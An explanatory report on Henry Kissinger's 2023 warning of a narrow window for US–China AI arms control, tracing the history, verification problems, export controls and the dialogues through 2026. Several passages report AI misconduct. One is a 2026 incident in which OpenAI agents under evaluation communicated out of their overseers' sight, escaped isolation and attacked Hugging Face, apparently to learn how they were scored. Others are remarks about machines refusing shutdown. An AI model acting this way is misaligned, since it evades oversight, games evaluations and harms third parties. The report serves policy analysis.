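# Henry Kissinger's 2023 forecast of a narrow window for US–China AI arms control

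## What did Kissinger predict in 2023?

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) served as US national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. In the last year of his life, he warned that the United States and China had only a limited time in which they could still agree on restraints for artificial intelligence (AI). He gave the warning in an interview published on 17 May 2023, The Economist's *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023). He returned to it on 13 October in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article written with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. The two texts contain several statements about how much time is left, which differ in who made them, what they are about and when the time runs out, and neither text gives a single clear forecast.

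### Kissinger and arms control

Arms control means limits that rival states accept on weapons or their use, by treaty, informal agreement or tacit restraint. Verification is the means by which one side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union show how the two fit together. Under the interim agreement of May 1972, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States kept to its existing 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to its 1,618. Each also accepted a ceiling on launch tubes in submarines, 710 for the Americans and 950 for the Soviets. A silo is large and stays where it is, so a satellite camera can count it. Warheads are harder to count, and the agreement had no limit on them; both sides could go on fitting several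 to one missile. (Counting was not the only reason. Nixon and Kissinger had already rejected a ban on multiple warheads.)

Kissinger negotiated the core of that bargain privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by the historians Garrity and Mahan, describes how he and Nixon hid this back channel from the secretary of state and the chief US negotiator. In January 1971 Kissinger offered to accept a treaty on missile defences if Moscow would freeze new missile construction, and by late April the Soviets had agreed to the outline. He also travelled to China twice that year, the first time in secret, to consult Premier Zhou Enlai before Nixon's visit in February 1972, according to ADST's *Nixon Goes to China* (2013).

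This history helps explain what he later meant by an agreement on AI. He told The Economist that he had come to value arms control talks partly because the two sides learned about each other's capabilities and thinking. A treaty was only one of the useful results such talks could produce.

### The earlier warnings

Kissinger became interested in AI by chance. He was about to skip a session on it at a transatlantic conference when Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, urged him to attend. The talk was about AlphaGo, a program that had taught itself the board game Go. Kissinger published his first major warning about AI, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, in The Atlantic in June 2018. He called for a US presidential commission on AI and predicted that without an early start the country would find it had "started too late". He gave no date, and his proposal did not involve China.

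Kissinger next turned to the comparison with arms control, which he thought a poor fit from the beginning. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in February 2019, according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), he described arms control as a "theory of numbers" and doubted that rivals could establish the necessary transparency for AI. By 2021 he was nonetheless calling for the United States and China to limit a high-tech conflict "by some kind of understanding", according to the South China Morning Post's *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*. In December of that year, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he said that the two countries had not even begun to discuss restraints. He added that a government that warns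 a rival about a danger may reveal a capability the rival has not yet developed, a problem that nuclear negotiators had faced in a milder form. A year later, in *The Push for Peace*, an essay for The Spectator, he suggested that fear of such disclosure was perhaps why consultations had still not begun.

None of these warnings had a deadline. Kissinger came closest to giving a time horizon at a forum in Washington National Cathedral on 16 November 2022, where he said that without limits the great powers were in "a mad race for some catastrophe". According to the columnist David Ignatius, in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, he told the audience that fighter aircraft could already fight without human intervention, and that the elaboration "50 years down the road" would be mind-boggling. Five months later he was talking about five years. The two figures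 are not directly comparable, since the first concerns the full development of AI and the second the growth of a danger. But large language models probably account for much of the change. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT between the two statements, and the models behind such chatbots come up repeatedly in the Economist conversation.

He gave the public a shorter version on 7 May 2023, when CBS (2023) broadcast an interview by the journalist Ted Koppel. Koppel suggested that human control of military AI was impossible in practice. Kissinger called it a highly desirable objective that the speed of AI would make "problematical" in a crisis. A blog post, *Henry Kissinger On A Potential Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (WNU Editor, 2023), reproduces more of the exchange. Kissinger worried about a president receiving advice from a machine because "we cannot double-check it", since nobody can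 review everything the machine has learned. He expected an AI arms race unlike earlier ones, in which each side could at least form a plausible theory of how it might prevail. Again he set no date. *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.* (Bove, 2023) quotes him as trying to do what he had once done for nuclear weapons and "call attention to the importance of the impact".

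### The Economist interview

The Economist interviewed Kissinger for more than eight hours over two days in late April 2023 about how to avoid a third world war. AI was one danger among several. Kissinger compared the United States and China to the European powers before 1914, with little room for concession on either side. He said two things made the present rivalry unlike earlier ones: mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, and AI. He spoke of weapons that recognise their own targets, of machines that might refuse to be shut off, and of machines that "could impose global pestilence". Military doctrine required a human in the chain of decision, but he did not think this would always be possible.

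Towards the end of the first day, the interviewer listed the risks from technology and from incautious conduct by the US and Chinese governments, then asked how much time was left. Kissinger replied that there was probably not enough "to give a perfect answer" and that the first step had to be mitigation. He then said he thought the technology would become "more and more dangerous when combined with the other factors, within five years".

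Every date in the forecast comes from that sentence, which is less precise than it seems. "The other factors" most naturally refers to the incautious conduct that the interviewer had just mentioned. Kissinger said that a danger would grow within five years, not that the two governments had five years to reach an agreement. Because he was answering a question about the time remaining, it is fair to infer a deadline from his reply, but not to quote him as setting one. He may also have meant five years as a round number for "soon". Earlier the same day he had said that Japan was heading towards becoming a nuclear power "in five years". *Henry Kissinger says the U.S. and China...* (Bove, 2023), Fortune magazine's report the day after publication, included the five-year forecast about Japan but not the one about AI.

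The longer range came from the interviewer. Later in the conversation, after the two had discussed how Britain, France and Germany failed in 1916 to make a peace that was within their reach, the interviewer recalled that "five to 10 years was the horizon" and worked out that five years led to 2028, in the next presidential term. Kissinger replied with a remark about the likely candidates and did not dispute the figure. He never states the range himself in the transcript, though he mentions "the next 10 years" once, when he asks how leaders might reach a world order that Europe, China and India could join. The interviewer may have combined Kissinger's two numbers, or Kissinger may have accepted the range in an exchange that the editors trimmed. Either way, the range was the time statesmen had to change course on war and peace in general, of which AI was only a part.

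Some newspapers reported Kissinger's forecast in much stronger terms than he had used. The Asia Business Daily, under the headline *Kissinger: "Third World War Within 5 Years..."*, reported that he had warned of a world war within five to ten years. International Business Times' *AI Could Supercharge China-USA Conflict, Affect Possible World War 3* was closer to the transcript but milder than Kissinger had been, reporting that AI could become a key factor in national security within five years.

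### The Foreign Affairs article

In October, Kissinger and Allison wrote that there were "just two AI superpowers", because only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They argued that this gave the two countries a "narrow window of opportunity" to create guidelines against the most dangerous uses and advances, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping should take up the subject at a summit.

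The argument assumes that only the United States and China can train the most advanced AI models, so an agreement between them would be enough to begin with. Kissinger had made a rougher version of the point in April, when he guessed that at a billion dollars each, there could be perhaps ten such systems in the world. The window for an agreement has no fixed closing date and lasts as long as the assumption holds, which could be two years or twenty.

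The article also includes a five-year figure, which is easy to mistake for the missing date. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before states build AI into their security structures, and they treated that moment as the same one at which machines begin "to set their own objectives". They reported that some unnamed experts thought this likely within five years, or by October 2028, but did not endorse the estimate. It is also unclear what would fulfil it. Kissinger had written in his 2018 essay that AI "establishes its own objectives", so by that usage the event had already happened.

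### What would count for and against the forecast

A warning to act soon or suffer is hard to score because the people who hear it can change the outcome. If Washington and Beijing agree on restraints and no disaster follows, the warning may have worked, or it may have been needless. If they fail to agree and there is still no disaster, the risk may have been small, or they may have been lucky. Judging the warning would require comparing the chance of disaster with and without an agreement, but we can observe only one of those outcomes. The same problem applies to nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison could point to 78 years of peace among the nuclear powers, but nobody can say how much of that peace the treaties produced, and Kissinger himself told The Economist that the avoidance of nuclear war "was never explicitly negotiated".

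Parts of the forecast do describe things that an observer can check, and these need separate tests.

Kissinger himself claimed that AI would become more dangerous by about April 2028. Evidence for this would include armed forces giving AI tasks in which officers have no time to check its advice, systems outside the laboratory resisting shutdown or acting against instructions, or AI making it easier to produce the agents of a pandemic. The best evidence would be a US–China crisis that AI had made worse, since Kissinger spoke of the technology in combination with other factors. Evidence against the claim would include a stall in AI's abilities, or safeguards that improved faster than the systems did. The absence of a catastrophe would show little, because a risk can rise for years without an accident. Kissinger deserves only modest credit if the claim comes true, because "more and more dangerous"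 was an easy prediction to make about a technology that was already advancing quickly.

The claim that the period for agreement ends between 2028 and 2033 can be attributed to Kissinger only because he did not object to it. An agreement before 2028 would not refute the claim, since the period would still have been open. The strongest evidence against it would be a substantial agreement that the United States and China first reach after 2033. It would also be wrong if the chance for agreement had ended before 2028. To support the claim, the two governments would have to reach no agreement during the period, try again later and fail because of the delay, for instance because their armed forces had come to depend on the AI systems in question.

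Any assessment of the forecast depends largely on what counts as an agreement. Kissinger asked what limits the two powers could achieve "either by agreement, or by practice, or indirectly", so a test that required a treaty would be stricter than his forecast. But if any unspoken restraint counts, a defender of the forecast can always say that one exists. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether each government has accepted a limit on what it does with AI and, separately, whether the other can verify it. The Lima statement of November 2024, in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, is the obvious borderline case.

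The claim about the window, though undated, is the easiest of these to check, at least in part. It depends on the two countries' lead in training the most advanced models. That lead would end if a laboratory in another country trained a model as good as the best American and Chinese ones, rather than just running a copy of someone else's. On Kissinger and Allison's reasoning, the window would then begin to close, and if the two governments had still agreed on nothing, the warning would look sound. It would look much weaker if Washington and Beijing reached a useful agreement after other countries had caught up, because the shared lead would have been unnecessary. The reasoning could also fail while the lead held, if the United States and China agreed on restraints but the dangerous uses spread anyway through people who didn't need a frontier model. In that case, the window would have been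 less valuable than Kissinger and Allison supposed.

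## Why did Kissinger and Allison think time was short, and were they right?

Kissinger and Allison took the history of nuclear weapons as proof that enemies can agree on restraints while still racing each other. But because AI differs from nuclear weapons, they thought the United States and China could not take decades to agree, as the nuclear rivals had.

### From nuclear restraint to a deadline

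In 1946 the United States proposed that a United Nations authority should be the only holder of atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison saw the more sweeping proposals for AI, including Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in development, as the same kind of plan. Such plans would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and in their view no great power has ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Washington and Moscow had more success with smaller agreements. Both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. Each also wanted the other's warheads to be safe from terrorists, so they told each other how they guarded them. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, while both were still trying to win the arms race.

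Kissinger and Allison thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb, but companies build AI, and companies competing with one another will give too little weight to the national interest. Washington therefore had to start talking with its own industry before it could negotiate abroad. AI is also digital, and much of what matters in it happens in laboratories and in people's heads, so a rival can't count it the way it counts missiles. And AI advances too fast for talks to take as long as they did for nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison concluded that restraints must come before each state builds AI into its security system. This seemed possible because the United States and China shared the lead in AI, so their two leaders could make a start.

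The nuclear record gives less support than Kissinger and Allison implied for their view that time was short. The United States and the Soviet Union had already relied on nuclear weapons for two decades when they first limited their missile launchers, under the 1972 SALT agreement. That is evidence that rivals can limit weapons they already depend on. If the same holds for AI, there is more time than Kissinger and Allison thought.

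*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, an article Lamberth and Scharre published five months before Kissinger and Allison's, offers better precedents for acting early. States agreed in advance not to use blinding lasers and not to place nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that such bans can be easier because armed forces do not yet rely on the weapon for defence. They expect military AI to become harder to regulate once it is in service. But they also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and many armed forces expect AI to be very valuable.

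### Who builds the most advanced AI

Companies still lead AI development. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre, and Moonshot, a private Chinese company, decided in July 2026 to publish its model Kimi K3. But governments do have one means of control that is easy to overlook when contrasting AI with the nuclear age. AI runs on advanced chips, which are physical goods, and the US government can decide who may buy American ones.

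The two-power premise, that only the United States and China can train the most advanced models, is open to question because China is a distant second in hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. These are only two sites, but the national picture is similar. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

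Chinese and American models are much closer in capability than the two countries' hardware. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with suitable computers can run or alter the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days such models take to reach scores that proprietary models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months. China can therefore train models close to the best with far less computing power, which is enough to make it a necessary party to any agreement. The premise still holds even though other countries train models too. A public consortium in Switzerland has built a national model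 on public supercomputers, but Mozilla presents it as an example of independence, not as a rival to the leaders.

It matters less now, however, because it concerns training, and people can use a published model without having trained it. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other organisations would be able to host and modify Kimi K3 themselves once Moonshot had released its weights. In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre reported that open versions of two well-known OpenAI models had appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Raschka's figure of 93 days is less than a quarter of that, though he measured something slightly different.

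If Washington and Beijing agreed only on how their own governments would use AI, everyone else could still download models a few months behind the frontier. That lag is an average over many abilities, so a particular dangerous skill might spread faster or slower. An agreement that also covered the publication of model weights would limit the spread more, since the companies that release the strongest weights are subject to one government or the other. But it could not recall weights that were already public, and according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

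### The pace of AI

The claim about speed has held up best. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

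In the talks Kissinger ran with the Soviets, sixteen months passed between his offer and the signing of the interim agreement. At METR's rate, the time horizon would double more than four times in that period, making it over twenty times as long. If negotiators drafted a limit around the abilities of current models, it would apply to very different models by the time they signed it.

Analysts disagree about how far to trust the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious objection by comparing extrapolations of METR's results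 with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

If Naam is right, AI is changing work more slowly than METR's chart suggests, and the same may be true in armed forces. That would give diplomats more time, but hardly decades. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of the AI company Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to the research. By contrast, McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that the world took about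 25 years to negotiate and bring into force a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

But rapid progress in AI does not rule out every kind of agreement. Cases collected by Lamberth and Scharre suggest that speed does most harm to rules that describe a technology in detail. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The later ban on blinding lasers forbids lasers designed to blind, without specifying technical details such as power, and has worked so far. A rule about what a government may do with AI could likewise outlast many generations of models, so Kissinger and Allison went too far in calling lengthy negotiations impossible, although their point is sound for limits on the models themselves.

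They also wanted restraints in place before machines "begin to set their own objectives". According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. This only partly fits the phrase, because the agents chose their own target but did so for a test that OpenAI had set. It also happened inside a company, so machines can evidently begin to do this before states build them into their security systems. Kissinger and Allison had treated the two as happening at the same time.

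### Can anyone check?

Kissinger and Allison wrote that restraints on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. By the same reasoning, few restraints on AI would emerge if its deployment is hard to observe. They raised this difficulty with the nuclear comparison but did not resolve it.

Lamberth and Scharre show why limits on military AI are hard to verify. A weapon guided by AI may look just like one without it. A government could pass an inspection and then update the software. States probably could not check whether a rival was keeping to a limit on AI in nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and decides on nuclear use. McNamara adds that others can copy many AI technologies fairly easily once someone has invented them. He therefore doubts that moral stigma, which has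 helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, would be enough to limit the spread of AI.

The most promising answer is to count hardware. McNamara argues that governments can track the chips that train AI models much as they track uranium and plutonium. Epoch AI's work on the Huawei site, which is similar to counting missile silos from orbit, gives some idea of how much an outsider can learn without cooperation. Cottier and Bye bought commercial satellite images, identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, and worked out how much heat the units could remove and so how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips the buildings held.

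It is much less exact, however. The 81,000 figure has a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000, and a photograph of a roof cannot show what the chips are computing. The 1972 agreement had a similar gap over warheads. A cap on computing power would also become less effective over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite research finding that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. Once a model's weights are public, the cap loses most of its effect, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

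Some arms restraints do not depend on formal inspections. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions do not require them, and the superpowers held back on anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre think states comply mostly because they fear the other side will respond in kind. That fear works only if breaches are discovered. It could support a rule on how uncrewed warships behave near other vessels, because nearby crews could watch them, but it would do much less to enforce a promise about software inside a command bunker. The lack of verification thus narrows the range of workable agreements, especially in the areas that worried Kissinger most.

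### Asking for help while withholding chips

A month after the article appeared, The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) objected to it on political grounds. The United States had imposed export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment bound for China in October 2022, and Beijing had responded in July 2023 by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, metals that the chip industry needs. Kissinger and Allison wanted China to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while Washington was trying to keep advanced AI out of China, which The Strategist called "an unlikely proposition".

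The controls have since grown, though not steadily. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the changes. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and new controls on some model weights. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. Under the older controls, Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop such rentals from circumventing the existing restrictions.

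The same rule formally removed the export category for model weights, even as Washington tightened its controls on chips. Lamberth and Scharre had warned that chip controls might need to be paired with controls on trained models to be effective.

None of this has stopped the two governments from talking. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported that the administration issued the new rule on the day Donald Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, an October 2024 essay, Allison answered the many American strategists who thought it "a fool's errand" to discuss AI risks with China. He reminded them that the United States and the Soviet Union had each wanted a nuclear monopoly but, failing that, preferred two nuclear powers to many. They therefore worked together against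 the spread of nuclear weapons while competing in everything else.

The reply shows that rivalry is compatible with talks, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. When Washington and Moscow agreed to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, both already had them. American export controls aim to keep China from becoming a leading AI power, and a Chinese government that believes this has good reason to see any limit on training as a way to make its disadvantage permanent. The United States might instead trade the controls for Chinese concessions. Kissinger made a similar trade with Moscow over missile defences, and China plainly wants access to chips. An administration that widens the controls just before a summit may be unwilling to trade them, or it may be trying to get more in return.

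By 2024 Allison was less insistent on the deadline. A year earlier he and Kissinger had thought the prospect of catastrophe compelling enough to require governments to act at once. Now he wrote that no one knew how likely the gravest risks were or what to do about them. He had also come to think that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons mattered more than the similarities. He still called China the only other AI superpower and still favoured exploring arms control with it. But he wrote of "the decisive decade ahead", without mentioning a narrow window or a five-year limit, and doubted that the US government would have much success in limiting AI during that decade.

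## What did they propose, and what has been carried out?

Kissinger proposed that the American and Chinese leaders start talking about AI and that a few trusted people on each side keep the talks going. He left treaties and international bodies for later. The leaders have since met about as often as he hoped, but their governments have done much less to create the rules and institutions that he and Allison wanted to come next.

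### The proposals

Kissinger made his first proposals in the interview with The Economist. He hoped an American president would tell Xi that their two countries were the greatest dangers to peace, and that they should agree to try to avoid destroying humanity. Each leader would then appoint a small group of advisers for this purpose. The two groups would have rapid access to each other and meet fairly often, and the leaders would meet "once or preferably twice a year" to review the agenda.

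When the interviewer asked where the two presidents might begin, Kissinger suggested that they quietly lower the rhetoric on Taiwan and start exchanges about technology. These would be "baby steps towards arms control", in which each side showed the other "controllable material about new capabilities". He did not explain "controllable", but he probably meant material that each government could select and limit.

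Kissinger had seen such an exchange go badly during arms control talks with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. When Kissinger began to describe what certain weapons could do, the Soviet minister of production became hysterical. Aides took the minister out and brought him back, but it happened again, and the discussion could not continue. Kissinger wondered afterwards whether even the Soviet foreign minister had known what his own country's weapons could do. He also expected opponents to object that China would learn more than it gave away. He granted that his approach might fail and said the United States had to be strong enough to survive the failure, but he saw no better alternative.

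In their article, which was entirely about AI, Kissinger and Allison first proposed domestic measures. They asked the president and Congress to set up a national commission of respected former leaders from business, Congress, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing capacity needed to train models such as GPT-4, and stress tests for extreme risks before a company released a new model. They also wanted each company at the frontier of AI to create a group to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work.

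Abroad, they wanted Biden and Xi to talk privately about AI, perhaps straight after the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. Each leader would explain his own view of the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. An advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists, and others who had thought about the subject, would prepare the next round of talks. The group would be modelled on Track II talks, in which well-placed private experts meet without formally representing their governments. Formal negotiations would come later, beginning with countries that had advanced AI programmes, and would aim to create an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

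### Would the agency override sovereignty?

The last proposal seems to conflict with the rest of the article. Kissinger and Allison rejected plans that they thought would override national sovereignty, including the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global governmental body to control AI. But the "International Agency for AI" that Marcus had argued for in April 2023 does not sound very different from what they proposed six months later.

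The IAEA's history removes part of the conflict. Unlike the UN authority that Washington proposed in 1946, the IAEA, founded in 1957, owns no atomic weapons. It promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspections are far more thorough in states that have renounced the bomb than in the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty, which open only the civilian sites they choose. Washington and Moscow could therefore support the agency without surrendering control of their arsenals.

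An AI agency built the same way would respect American and Chinese sovereignty, but it would be weak in the two countries where it mattered most, because their companies train the most advanced models. Inspectors who could enter those companies' laboratories only by invitation would see little of the danger that Kissinger and Allison described. If inspectors had the right to enter, the agency would come close to the kind of body the two men had dismissed. They did not say which powers it should have. On the most charitable reading, they objected to demanding such a body at the outset and would have accepted one that the leading states negotiated themselves.

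### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, during the week of the APEC meeting. They affirmed that the risks of advanced AI needed attention and agreed that their governments would hold talks on them. They also restored the military contacts that China had suspended in August 2022. Kissinger died on 29 November.

The outcome was close to what Kissinger and Allison had requested, but they had asked for an extended conversation on AI alone, and the summit covered AI, Taiwan, fentanyl and many other subjects in about four hours. Their article probably did little to bring about the summit, because officials had been preparing for it since before October. At most, the article helped move AI up the agenda.

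The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and lasted a day. The American delegation, mostly technology officials, wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems and also raised China's misuse of AI. A diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation, which protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides published separate accounts and announced no joint measures.

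In August 2024 China's foreign ministry said there would be a second round of talks, but none took place before Biden left office in January 2025. The most likely reason is that in Geneva China wanted to discuss export controls, which the Americans did not consider a subject for a meeting on AI safety, and the Americans had little else to offer. After the November 2024 election, the departing administration had few weeks to try again. Biden and Xi met that month in Lima, where they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

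### The scientists and the advisers

Private experts have talked much more steadily than governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Chinese and Western scientists met in England in October 2023 for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

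These meetings show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on fairly specific limits. But universities and private organisations set up the meetings, and no leader is obliged to read the results. Kissinger and Allison wanted Biden and Xi to create the advisory group, so that its work would feed directly into the two leaders' next conversation.

Two official channels come closer to the small groups of advisers Kissinger proposed. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi, in Vienna in May 2023, days before The Economist published the interview, and they met several more times over the next fifteen months. Under Trump, the main channel has been between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Both channels have given the leaders' deputies regular access to each other, but the Bessent–He channel is for trade, and the two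 began discussing AI late.

### American rules on testing

On 30 October 2023, seventeen days after the article appeared, Biden signed an executive order that overlapped with some of its proposals. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations had to inform the government and share their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. This reporting matched, or nearly matched, the monitoring of computing capacity that Kissinger and Allison had in mind. The order was weaker than their proposal on testing because it required companies to report results but did not make release depend on them.

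The order lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Since then, federal testing before release has formally depended on the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to such tests in August 2024. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

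Congress did not create the national commission while Biden was president. The House formed a task force of 24 of its own members, which reported in December 2024. Kissinger and Allison had pointed to a different model, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, who had introduced Kissinger to AI, chaired that commission. Its 2021 recommendations influenced the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

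### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the first of three meetings that year. Four months later, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, trade negotiators Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations, then in their eighth round.

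At the end of the state visit of 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and reported that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for the technology (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chinese state media continued to write "artificial intelligence". In its account of the leaders' meeting, China said that AI must remain under human control.

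Trump and Xi also agreed on a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthrough. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Stability of that kind would address a weakness of Kissinger's approach, which relied heavily on the wisdom of two leaders.

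Neither government has explained publicly what would count as an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear how serious an event would have to be, or what each side would tell the other. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Washington could reasonably have treated it as a domestic matter because the attack began in one company's test and struck another company, while Beijing could reasonably have wanted to know at once that American agents had escaped their test environment.

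Some Chinese participants wanted firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What China and the US will discuss in their November AI dialogue). Its sources said that time had been very short in September and that the negotiators had left the concrete questions for November. The account suggested that the two sides first agree on what a major risk is and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It proposed that they then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what would happen if a government failed to report one.

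### Did the November exchange take place?

The White House said the next exchange would occur by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced "the next round" for November, which implies that China counted the New York talks as the first. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of that round as upcoming. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet the following week, to share methods of testing AI and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. This suggests that the September agreement had not yet put the channel into operation.

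The official accounts do not show whether the next session of the AI dialogue took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that at the leaders' meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It mentioned no session of the AI dialogue. Bessent spoke afterwards of an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but the leaders themselves had reached it. Five days later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next) still described the next dialogue as set for November.

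There is therefore no confirmation that the exchange took place, and no confirmed list of participants or results. Xinhua did not mention it, which is some evidence that it did not happen, because the agency had reported the September session promptly. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) appeared on 21 September, the Monday after the weekend talks. But the evidence is weak, since a report on a meeting of presidents may well leave out a session between officials.

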